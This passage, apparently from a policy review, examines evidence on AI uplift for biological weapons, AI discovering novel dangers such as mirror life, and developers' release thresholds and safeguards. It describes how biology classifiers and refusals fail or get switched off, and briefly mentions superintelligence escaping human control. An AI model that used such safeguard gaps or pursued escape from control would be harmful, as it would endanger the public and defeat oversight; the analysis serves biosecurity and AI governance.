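It is less clear whether AI models still give beginners only a little help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues' 2025 trial is still the best measurement of what beginners do at the bench, but companies have since replaced every model it tested. The newest replacements, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), came out on 9 November and are two versions of the same underlying model. Fable is available to everyone and has strong biology safeguards, while Mythos is available to organisations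 that apply and are approved. Neither the 2025 trial nor higher test scores can show how much a model like this helps beginners. The trial didn't include it, and models already did very well on written tests in 2025, when beginners still struggled in the laboratory. Only another laboratory trial would show how much has changed.

### Trained scientists

Several of Anthropic's trials have used people with doctorates instead of beginners. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two of these. In one, biologists with no background in weapons had 16 hours to write a full protocol for a difficult procedure that scientists had already published. Twelve of them used Mythos Preview and six had only the internet. On average, the protocols from the Mythos Preview group earned 64% of the available marks, compared with 37% for the internet group.

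The protocols would still have failed. The graders checked for 18 critical errors, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and the Mythos Preview group made 4.3 of them on average. The best protocol had two. Ten other biologists used the older Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 6.6 errors. In an earlier trial, people using that model's predecessor averaged only 5.6. They had an extra day, but the reversal also suggests that results can vary a lot between groups of this size. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 errors when it wrote protocols by itself, so the biologists did not improve on the model by this measure.

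The other trial had no comparison group. Ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write detailed plans for a biological catastrophe, again in up to 16 hours. Outside experts did not judge any plan to be both greatly helped by the model and likely to succeed. They thought the results were similar to those for earlier models.

Anthropic found stronger signs of uplift in the exercise it ran for Mythos 5. Six biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, worked on a beneficial research problem with access to the model. Three of the biologists were specialists in the subject and three were not. Two of the three non-specialist teams beat every specialist team. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI tools, but the teams did it in 16 hours.

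Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the advantage of specialist knowledge. The result is consistent with that, but there were only six teams. If specialists and non-specialists were equally good, non-specialist teams would take the first two places one time in five by chance. No team worked without a model, so the time saved was estimated rather than measured.

Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Claude Mythos 5.1, and this time the specialists did slightly better. The model's September 2026 system card reports that the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and that the strongest non-specialist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model. The two exercises suggest that a model can remove most of a specialist's advantage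 on a planning task, at least for someone who already has a doctorate in a related field, but they are not evidence about beginners.

Experts who tried to get dangerous help from the models gave more moderate ratings. On Anthropic's scale, 0 means the model offers nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means it helps about as much as a world-leading expert would. The median rating from biology experts was 2 for both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5.1, and no expert has given any model a 4. Opinions varied a good deal, with two chemistry experts giving Mythos 5.1 a 3 and a third giving it a 0.

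Anthropic uses stronger language in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, where it writes that its assessments show Fable 5 "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor, meaning capabilities the person could not find anywhere else. That is hard to reconcile with a typical rating of 2, unless it refers to the model's best performances rather than its usual ones. In the Mythos 5 trials, five teams of three tried to plan a catastrophe with the model's help and reported moderate to high uplift, but every plan still had critical gaps. So "significant uplift" can describe a real improvement in a plan that would still fail. Anthropic says it is difficult to be fully confident whether its models could significantly help people with basic technical training, and it applies stronger protections without waiting for certainty.

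### Who gains more?

Experts probably get more from a model than beginners do, because they know what to ask for, can supply the facts that matter, and can often tell when an answer is wrong. In the Mythos 5.1 tests, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans. Anthropic's chemistry testers similarly found that Mythos 5 gave more capable help to users with more expertise. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to bridge gaps in their knowledge. These experts are already competent and may lack only one or two things.

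But several of the experts who tested Mythos Preview independently concluded that it helps most with subjects the user knows little about. One of them warned that this might be partly an illusion, because people are worse at noticing errors outside their own subject. Hong and colleagues found no sign that previous biology experience changed how much a model helped, but all their volunteers were near beginners, so the trial provides little evidence about experts.

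Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a gain. Suppose a model raises an expert's chance of completing a dangerous project from 10 to 20 per cent, and everyone else's from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 (these rates are invented). The expert's chance rises by far more percentage points, but it only doubles, while everyone else's rises tenfold. With Righetti's estimates of 150,000 people with biology doctorates and 220 million others, the model would add 15,000 capable experts and 198,000 capable people from the larger group.

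With Righetti's estimates of each group's willingness, the experts would account for nearly twice as much of the added risk as everyone else, even though the larger group looks more dangerous before willingness is considered. A different guess about either success or willingness could easily reverse that ranking.

Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 described five cases of scientists using models in worrying ways. Five cases can't show how common such use is, especially as a company finds only the cases that its monitoring picks up. They also lack a comparison group, so they can't be used to measure how much the models raised anyone's chance of causing harm. Controlled trials can measure that, but the two laboratory trials described above recruited only beginners. The evidence on experts comes from written plans and protocols, and Hong's results are a reason not to assume that better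 plans and protocols will lead to better results in the laboratory.

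## Could AI find dangerous methods that nobody knows yet?

Most trials of AI assistance measure how well models teach. They test whether a beginner, or a scientist from a neighbouring field, can use a model's help to complete a task that others already know how to do. A model that teaches well gives more people access to dangerous methods that specialists already know, but a model that makes discoveries could find a new one.

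Discovering new dangerous methods with AI calls for different precautions from teaching known ones. A government can prepare for a threat its scientists understand, and a company can train a model to refuse questions about it. Nobody can list unknown methods in advance, which is one reason to set a separate threshold for novel threats.

Published findings can add up to something dangerous that nobody has noticed. Nielsen uses the term "scientific dysergy" for moderately worrying discoveries that combine into something much worse. He also thinks that much of an outstanding scientist's work is putting together what is already in the literature. A model that has read most of the literature might find such a combination without any new experiments.

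### Why obedient models might not be enough

AI companies try to make their models safe mainly through alignment, which means getting a model to do what its developers and users intend and to refuse harmful requests. In his 2025 talk on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at almost any intellectual task, Nielsen argues that alignment cannot remove the danger. He thinks the more basic problem is the power superintelligence would give to whoever ends up using it, whether people or machines. He also thinks it could escape human control, which is what most people who fear it imagine.

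Nielsen argues that people will want machines that understand the world as deeply as possible because the benefits are enormous, but the same understanding can be used for harm. A developer can train a model to withhold dangerous knowledge, but somebody has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous. Armies, companies and open-source programmers will decide differently. Understanding reality is a much clearer goal, and anyone with enough resources can pursue it. Nielsen therefore calls alignment "intrinsically an unstable situation" and expects somebody to build models with fewer restraints, often by adapting the techniques used to build the restrained ones.

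He also thinks that alignment research brings the danger closer. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his concern about AI safety, began developing the technique in the mid-2010s. It made ChatGPT polite enough to become one of the most rapidly adopted consumer products in history, and that success helped to start an expensive race towards superintelligence.

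Nielsen calls this kind of work "market-supplied safety", because companies pay for it to sell their products, much as airlines pay for safe aircraft. Markets do much less about harms that appear years later or fall on other people, as asbestos and air pollution did. He would rather people worked on governance, on defences outside the AI companies, or on slowing AI down. He fears that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

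A well-aligned model could refuse to develop dangerous technology, even for a user with good intentions. If it were clever enough to discover such a technology, it might also foresee the danger and stop. People have sometimes foreseen such dangers. Szilard thought of the chain reaction about five years before anyone discovered fission, and saw early on that it could lead to a bomb. But a single capable model without this restraint could make the discovery anyway. How much refusals help therefore depends on how far the models that refuse are ahead of those that don't, and on whether people use that lead to prepare.

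Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and Nielsen's colleague at the Astera Institute, raises a different objection. He argues that if one superintelligence comes to dominate the world, there will be no rival models to worry about, and its alignment will matter more than anything else. Nielsen replies that alignment would still be only part of making AI safe, and that companies will supply plenty of it anyway.

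Nielsen makes a good case that obedient models would not remove the danger. His claim that alignment research has made things worse is harder to assess. Without training on human feedback, companies might have found another way to make chatbots pleasant to use, and the race might have begun only a year or two later. He would have to weigh that lost time against the harm alignment prevents, including the help a less restrained model would have given attackers. He doesn't estimate either the lost time or the harm prevented.

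### A century of research in ten years

Nielsen fears that superintelligence would find dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people have. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse conclude that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

They illustrate this by imagining the century after 1925 at ten times the speed. About 200 days pass between the discovery of nuclear fission and the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. People would still think and negotiate at their normal speed, so it would be like living through the real century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

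The calculation uses a standard model from the economics of growth, in which technology improves each year at a rate proportional to

*S*<sup>0.75</sup> × *A*<sup>−2.4</sup>,

where *S* is total research effort and *A* is the level of technology so far. The exponent of 0.75 means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, since some of them duplicate each other's work. The negative exponent means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

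To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort would have to rise by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. It would then have to keep growing to offset the increasing difficulty of research. Human research effort has grown by about 4 per cent a year, so sustaining ten times the pace would require growth of about 40 per cent a year, or a further 29-fold increase over a decade. The total increase would be about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI research effort to grow at least ten billion-fold in the decade after it matches the human total, so their conclusion would hold even if that forecast were far too high.

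The time that experiments take is a more serious problem for the argument. If the number of laboratories and the amount of physical work stay fixed, and together account for 30 per cent of what goes into research, research effort would have to increase roughly 7,000-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for a 10,000-fold increase. They also consider a harsher model, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which extra researchers gradually run out of useful things to do while they wait for experiments that must happen one after another. In that model, even ten million times the effort makes progress only about 13 times faster, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that on those assumptions the case "no longer seems clear".

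MacAskill and Moorhouse's century of progress is also an average over all fields. They say it could come from mathematics, computer science and subjects that rely on simulation, even if medicine did not advance at all. It might therefore include much less than a century of progress in biology or weapons. But they expect new weapons of mass destruction, and think the yearly risk of a global catastrophe would be significantly higher for many years.

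If a simple recipe for mass-casualty harm exists and research would eventually find it, faster research leaves the recipe just as dangerous but reduces the time available to prepare. Suppose a defence takes five years to build. If research moved ten times faster than it does today, those five years would bring discoveries that would otherwise have taken fifty, and any dangerous ones would arrive before the defence was ready.

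### What AI has discovered so far

Well before today's models, AI found things that experts had missed, at least in narrow fields. People had been playing the board game Go for more than two thousand years when a program called AlphaGo Master beat the best of them. Nielsen recalls that Ke Jie, one of the greatest human players, said it had revealed that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". Another older system, AlphaChip, helped design several generations of Google's AI chips, producing in hours layouts that used to take people weeks or months.

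A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and losing one harms nobody, but a discovery about living things is harder to confirm. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from data that people had already collected. Nielsen writes that AlphaFold 2 and later models are becoming useful for designing proteins, despite significant limits.

He finds that biologists disagree sharply about whether AI will go on to design much more complicated biological systems nearly from scratch, but he thinks progress is too fast to dismiss the idea. Someone still has to make and test whatever a model designs before anyone knows whether it works.

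An untested method of causing mass harm would likewise be only a guess. A model might suggest a thousand methods, most of which wouldn't work, and somebody would have to find out which ones did. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect simulations, better-chosen experiments and eventually robots to make this easier. Some methods are also easier to test than others. If a method needs only ordinary skill and easily obtained means, testing it may not need much more. On Nielsen's imaginary planet, where sand can burn, the first successful test would itself have caused the catastrophe.

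### Mirror life

Scientists have publicly identified at least one technology, mirror life, that they think nobody should fully develop. Many molecules in living things have a left-handed and a right-handed form, and all known life mostly uses the same form of each kind of molecule. A mirror organism would be built entirely from the opposite forms. No such organism exists, and none could evolve from existing life, but people might one day make one in a laboratory.

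In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria could cause catastrophic harm. Natural defences might not recognise the bacteria, which could then cause deadly infections in people, animals and plants and irreversibly damage ecosystems. The scientists recommended that mirror organisms "should not be created" unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), scientists had discussed the possible risks informally for decades, but nobody assessed them thoroughly until the technology began to look feasible. By then, some scientists had started early work towards making mirror bacteria.

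A report by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) quotes a critic, Dr Perrin, who thought the assessment said too little about how the immune system might respond and which existing drugs might help. WHO thinks treatment options would be limited and that protecting every species at risk would probably be impossible.

There is currently no simple recipe for mirror life. WHO expects it to be at least a decade away and to require large investments and major technical advances. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), by researchers at RAND, estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. If the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse describe applied here, that would shrink to one to three years, but they expect AI to have more trouble speeding up this kind of laboratory work.

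Since the warning, scientists have mostly agreed on the aim but not on how to enforce it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, reported that leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe, including several who had once tried to create mirror bacteria, now agree that nobody should. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* describes a similar statement signed at a 2025 biotechnology conference, and a recommendation by UNESCO's bioethics committee for a precautionary global moratorium. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's public research funder, only added the subject to its guidance on research that could be misused. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, told the magazine he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. The UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, in its brief *Mirror Life*, wants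 international guardrails in place well before anyone can make such an organism.

The strongest government action so far is a July 2026 policy that stops federal funding for the life-science research the United States Government (2026) considers most dangerous. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, lists mirror life among the prohibited subjects. Researchers who break the rules can lose their federal funding and be ineligible for new life-science grants for five years. The policy does not cover privately funded work, and Congress would have to pass a new law to regulate it. Huxiu also reports that no government has banned mirror-life research by law, and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is appropriate yet.

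Preventing the creation of mirror-image organisms is difficult partly because related research is useful. Individual mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, and WHO does not regard them as a major concern. Scientists are still discussing which steps towards mirror-image organisms, if any, they should avoid. Ireland (2026) quotes the synthetic biologist John Glass in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* as saying that pretty much everyone opposes creating such organisms, but writes that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

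This is still close to the most favorable case for avoiding a black ball. Scientists saw the danger early, the work is slow and expensive, and giving it up would sacrifice little. The Carnegie Endowment contrasts this work with nuclear weapons, which gave the countries that had them a strategic advantage. A discovery that was quick to make, or that also cured a common disease, would be far harder to leave alone.

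### Could a model have foreseen the danger?

The warning about mirror life also gave Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of the authors of the technical report behind it, an unusual chance to test AI models. While the report was still secret, he knew of a danger that the models could not have read about. Esvelt (2025), in *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, describes what he did with it. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

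He gave 12 people with graduate training in biology an hour to predict what would happen if someone created and released a mirror bacterium. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and the web, and two could use only the web. Their predictions were scored out of 100 against the report's conclusions. The people with the model averaged 28.5 and the other two averaged 43.5, a difference that was not statistically significant. An old magazine article on the subject scored 36. The model did not appear to help the biologists recognize the danger.

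Esvelt then questioned the same model himself, trying not to reveal what he knew, and its summary scored 80. Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, scored 5 when he tried the same thing. He suggests that models pass through stages. At first they cannot reason about a danger even with guidance, and later they can do so only for someone who already knows about it. A more advanced model might reveal the danger to an expert who didn't know about it, and eventually to anyone.

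The experiment was tiny, and Esvelt presents it as a case study. Two people make a very weak comparison group, and he acknowledges that his knowledge probably helped him keep the model away from irrelevant ideas. Language models also did the grading. But the task was hard, since all 43 scientists who wrote the warning had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could thrive in the wild.

Both models are long out of date, and nobody can simply repeat the test with a new one, because the warning has been public for two years and a recent model was probably trained on it. A fair test would need another danger that only a few experts know about. Esvelt proposes that biologists with private concerns could test new models under secure conditions, though he expects recruiting them for every release to be difficult. Until people do this and publish at least the overall result, outsiders will have little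 idea whether current models could reveal a new danger to an expert who wasn't looking for one.

### Using the same ability for defence

A model that can discover dangers can also help people prepare for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend developing protective technologies as early as possible, including better ways to detect new diseases. If AI speeds up that work as much as it speeds up dangerous research, the extra discoveries won't necessarily leave civilisation worse off.

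Once people have found a defence, however, they still have to manufacture it, pay for it and get it to everyone who needs it, and AI may speed up those steps much less than it speeds up the discovery. An attacker who has found a simple recipe has far less left to do. Defenders therefore gain most from AI if they can use the strongest models before attackers can.

Governments are beginning to watch for this kind of discovery. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July policy sets up an interagency group to track advances where AI and biology meet, including research done entirely on computers. The policy does not ban using AI in hazardous biological projects. The group could use AI to look for dangers before anyone else finds them, but it would then have to keep the details secret, as with Ćirković's map of the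 technology tree.

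## What rules do developers use to decide on a release?

A company must decide whether to release a new model before anyone can be sure how dangerous it is. Most of the largest developers have published a frontier safety policy, which sets out in advance how they will make this decision for their most capable ("frontier") models. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had a policy by December of that year. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily, but some laws now require them.

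### From a threshold to a decision

A policy starts with a threat model, which describes how somebody could use an AI model to cause severe harm. The company then sets a capability threshold, the minimum ability a model would need to be used this way, and tests new models against it. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds protections, assesses the remaining risk, and decides whether it is acceptable.

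The protections include safeguards and security against theft, since a thief who copied the model's weights (its trained parameters) could remove the safeguards. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated safety officer make the final decision. Nine of the twelve companies in METR's comparison have set conditions for holding back a release, and eight have set conditions for stopping development.

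Testing is the hardest part, because exam questions and written plans can reassure a company only while its models do badly on them. A model that does badly probably won't help a novice much, but one that does well might help a great deal or hardly at all. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI accepts that some tests can rule out a dangerous ability but can't establish it. It also treats its results as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it.

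### Known and novel weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI set separate thresholds for known and novel threats. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, does not.

| | Known threats | Novel threats | Baseline for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use a chemical or biological weapon that might do catastrophic damage | The model could replace scarce, world-leading experts, so that a well-funded team could develop a new weapon as harmful as Covid-19 or worse | The best AI models of 2023 (novel threats) |
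| OpenAI | The model could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat | The model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could produce a biological threat, known or new, with no human help | The tools available in 2021 (known threats) |
| Google | One threshold for both: the model could help people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | The same threshold | A world without generative AI |

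The Anthropic wording comes from the version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. Anthropic calls its thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. OpenAI calls its thresholds High and Critical in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Tier 2 and Tier 3 in the governance framework it published in May to meet new legal requirements (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI still bases its own decisions on the Preparedness Framework, though Constantin reported in August that the company was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

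OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes High models, which could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm", from Critical models, which could open up unprecedented new ones. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models also need them during development.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), updated in April, sorts dangers by how much harm they could do, not by whether they are new. It has a lower level for attacks that would do significant but not severe harm. Google measures how much a model helps in "reference scenarios", so a new kind of weapon would count if Google had thought of a scenario involving it and the weapon did enough damage there.

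All three companies leave a good deal to judgement. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01 per cent of novices or all of them. Righetti counts about 20 million people with science or engineering degrees who could afford to attempt an attack, so the two readings would mean 2,000 newly capable people or 20 million. Anthropic's phrase "significantly help" is vague in the same way.

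The companies' rules also cover different amounts of harm. OpenAI's governance framework covers single incidents that kill more than 50 people, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons starts at the scale of a pandemic that killed millions. So when two companies announce that their models have reached a threshold, the models may not be equally dangerous.

Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 has reached the company's threshold for known weapons but not the one for novel weapons. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI similarly rated GPT-6 Astra High but not Critical for biology and chemistry. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the biological abilities of GPT-6 Astra's successor, but no distinct jump.

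### The decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic first applied its stronger protections in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its policy at the time had a threshold much like today's threshold for known weapons. The policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use such weapons.

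Anthropic changed its policy in October 2024, and that change largely determined how it would use the evidence. Until then, the policy had relied on tests specified in advance. Afterwards, the company had to make the case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If it couldn't, it had to apply the protections even if nobody had shown that the model was dangerous.

By 2025 it was hard to argue that models added little to what people could already find on the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that within a year Claude went from scoring below experts on SecureBio's virology test to scoring comfortably above them. Anthropic also gave people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Opus 4 without its safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans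 had far fewer critical failures.

There was some evidence on the other side from a 2024 laboratory trial with eight people, in which Anthropic found no sign that Claude helped them. But both groups did surprisingly well, which made it harder to argue that a lack of practical skill would stop a beginner. The tasks were fairly basic, though, and eight people are too few to show much either way.

Anthropic decided that for Opus 4, "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible", but it did not claim that the model had crossed the threshold. It tightened its security and added classifiers that blocked a narrow class of information about weapons. It described this response as precautionary and provisional.

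Earlier that month, Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the model. The company reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the safeguards than from theft. This is plausible, but a thief who published the weights would also give many people an unguarded model. The timing was also awkward, because Anthropic relaxed the requirement shortly before it first had to comply.

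The argument for acting without proof is that leaving out safeguards that were needed would do much more harm than adding ones that weren't. In Righetti's model of bioterrorism, expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year if people have a powerful AI assistant without safeguards. If there is a one in ten chance that a new model helps that much, and safeguards would prevent half of the added deaths, they would save an average of 600 lives a year. These numbers are very rough, but even a much smaller benefit could justify classifiers that add somewhat to a company's costs and sometimes block a legitimate biologist. A company can also relax its safeguards if later evidence is reassuring, but it can't take back help a model has already given.

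OpenAI soon made a similar decision. It wrote in *ChatGPT agent* that it had no "definitive evidence" that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the protections for a High model anyway. In 2026 OpenAI applied the same reasoning to cyberattacks when it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level.

This rule would be very demanding if companies applied it to every threshold, because nobody can completely rule out an ability. Anthropic seems to ask for less certainty about novel weapons than it did about known ones in 2025. It is somewhat uncertain whether Mythos 5.1 could replace rare experts, but it acts on its best judgement that the model could not. The difference matters less in practice because Anthropic kept strong biology safeguards on the version it released to everyone.

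### Did the tests measure the danger?

Soon after Opus 4 was released, the research group Epoch AI examined what eight AI companies had published about their biological tests. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* concludes that the tests gave no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons.

Sets of questions that a computer could mark made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's. Models had quickly reached top scores on most of these sets, so the scores no longer distinguished a very capable model from a dangerous one. Epoch AI thought SecureBio's virology test was more informative than the others, but was wary of treating a high score on it as proof of uplift.

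Other tests might have been more realistic, but the companies revealed too little about them for outsiders to tell. In the trial of written plans for Opus 4, for example, the group with only the internet scored 25 per cent, and Anthropic would have been seriously concerned if the model had multiplied that score by five. That would be 125 per cent, which is impossible if the maximum was 100, and Anthropic had not explained the scale. Epoch AI accepts that some details could help an attacker, but the range of possible scores would not. It adds that companies have a reason to test too little or to report less than they find, because a worrying result creates extra work and delay. It found no published biological tests from four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek).

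The published tests also did little to answer sceptics, because a written test doesn't measure manual skill or the difficulty of getting into a well-equipped laboratory. Epoch AI suspected that sceptics overstate the importance of manual skill, but thought answering them would probably require trials in real laboratories. The large trial that Hong and colleagues ran that summer was a start, though its results were consistent with either a modest benefit or none.

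Epoch AI still considered Anthropic's decision "largely justified". This is consistent with its criticism, because weak tests don't settle whether a model is dangerous, and a company that waited for strong evidence of danger would have an incentive to test badly. But people sometimes cite the Opus 4 decision as evidence that the model was dangerous, and it is poor evidence of that because the tests were weak.

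### When safety depends on safeguards

Before 2025, developers could mostly argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to help with a weapon. This is the simplest safety argument, and it doesn't depend on how clever an attacker is or whether the company's safeguards work. Anthropic and OpenAI now treat their best models as able to give a novice meaningful help with known weapons, so for these threats they have to argue that their safeguards will stop the models from giving that help.

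Developers rely on several layers of safeguards. Anthropic (2026) lists four that it planned in 2024: limits on who can use which version of a model, classifiers that run while the model answers, slower and more thorough monitoring afterwards, and a quick response when somebody finds a way around the other layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, also describes several layers, including training, blocking and monitoring.

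SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra show why layered safeguards are useful. In an early version with the classifiers switched off, the model itself rarely refused one set of dangerous requests. The versions with full safeguards refused them throughout, so one layer had made up for a weakness in another. After SecureBio reported the weakness to OpenAI, the company supplied an updated version that refused all of the requests.

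A safeguard also has to be switched on. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had been off for contractors' conversations for eleven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the company's risk report. The risk was probably much lower than if the classifiers had been off for the public, since a company presumably knows more about its contractors. But this was an ordinary lapse, and no test of the model's abilities would have revealed it.

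Developers still argue that their models aren't capable enough to help with novel weapons, but this is becoming harder to check. The *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* agrees that the model probably falls short of Anthropic's threshold, but warns that the same level of testing will likely be too shallow for more powerful models.

### Dangers that are not on any list

Developers have to define what a classifier should detect. For known weapons, specialists can list the dangerous subjects and fill gaps as they notice them. Most users will never ask about anything on the list.

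The inhabitants of Nielsen's imaginary planet, where sand can burn, could not make such a list. Their classifiers might block questions about poisons and explosives, but nobody would think to block ones about making oxygen. If someone asked a capable model to investigate the properties of sand, the request and most of the answers would look like ordinary chemistry.

Companies that try to prepare for novel threats mostly add to the list of uses they guard against. If a model reaches Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, the company promises to extend its protections to more uses, covering the most likely routes to such a weapon. This should help with dangers that specialists can partly foresee, such as a variation on something they already understand, but it would do little about a danger that nobody suspects.

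A simple recipe that nobody has yet discovered also fits the thresholds badly. Thresholds for known threats cover novices who follow methods that specialists already understand, while those for novel threats cover experts or well-funded teams who develop something new. Nielsen's worst case combines the two, with a model discovering a new method so easy that novices can then use it without an expert. Such a model might well cross a threshold for novel threats first, but not necessarily. Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a model can replace rare experts through the whole process of developing a chemical or biological weapon. A simple recipe might not need that process, and the weapon might be neither chemical nor biological.

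Anthropic has a broader threshold for models that could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as energy and weapons development. But for now it tests for this only in AI research, where it thinks progress is easiest to measure.

OpenAI has begun to measure something closer to general research ability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes its description of EUREKA-Bench, a test in which a model has to invent new methods for solving problems in computational biology. OpenAI scores the methods on how well they work and how original they are. It runs the test because it thinks scientific creativity could lead to threatening lines of research that are "hard to anticipate". A high score might show that a list of known weapons is no longer enough, though it wouldn't show that the model can find a weapon.

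A company that can't list the dangers can still choose who uses the model's research ability, judging the user instead of trying to recognise every dangerous question. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* promises advanced biological capabilities to institutions with the mission, expertise, governance and safeguards to use them responsibly. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life sciences model, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards.

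Verified access works best against people who intend harm and can't pass the checks. It works less well against a trusted insider, and it offers little protection against an honest scientist who discovers something terrible by accident, because a scientist like Szilard would have passed any check. A company would also have to restrict ordinary research, not just questions about weapons, which would remove much of the model's value.

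How far a company should go therefore depends partly on how likely it thinks undiscovered recipes are. If the friendly world hypothesis is right, it makes sense to keep a good list of known dangers and release models widely, because those dangers make up most of the risk. Someone who agrees with Nielsen would want to keep strong research models away from most people, and might not want anyone to build them. A company that is unsure could release a model widely for everyday work and limit long, independent research projects to verified users.

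A company that believes such recipes may exist also has less reason to rely on learning from mistakes. The LessWrong post on OpenAI's framework considers biological misuse relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own computers, because small-scale misuse will probably come first and the company can then withdraw the model. That is reasonable for a known weapon that takes months of work, since an attacker would need help many times and might attract attention. But if a recipe is simple once found, one answer from the model could be enough, and people would still know the recipe after the company withdrew the model.

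### How much does one more model add?

A company may also argue that its model, though dangerous, adds little risk because people can already get the same help from existing models and other sources. Google considers this added risk, called marginal risk, among other factors before a release. It expects its release to add little risk if other public models are as capable and have few protections. When OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, it also said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

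The reasoning is sometimes correct. If anyone can already use an equally capable model without safeguards, withholding a second one prevents very little harm and deprives people of its benefits.

But every developer can make the same argument. Righetti estimates the yearly chance of a deliberate epidemic at 0.15 per cent today and 1.05 per cent in his AI scenario without safeguards. Suppose five companies each offer such an unprotected model, and one model helps an attacker as much as all five would. If any one company withdrew its model, the risk would stay at 1.05 per cent, so each company could truthfully say that its own model adds no risk. Yet together the five models have added 0.9 percentage points, and the risk would fall back if all five were withdrawn.

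The baselines in the thresholds partly guard against this. Anthropic compares a model's abilities with the tools of 2023, OpenAI with those of 2021, and Google with a world without generative AI. A model can't fall below these thresholds just because its rivals have improved. But Google does compare the model with its rivals later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If each company accepts slightly more risk because the last one did, the total risk could rise a lot without any company taking a large step.

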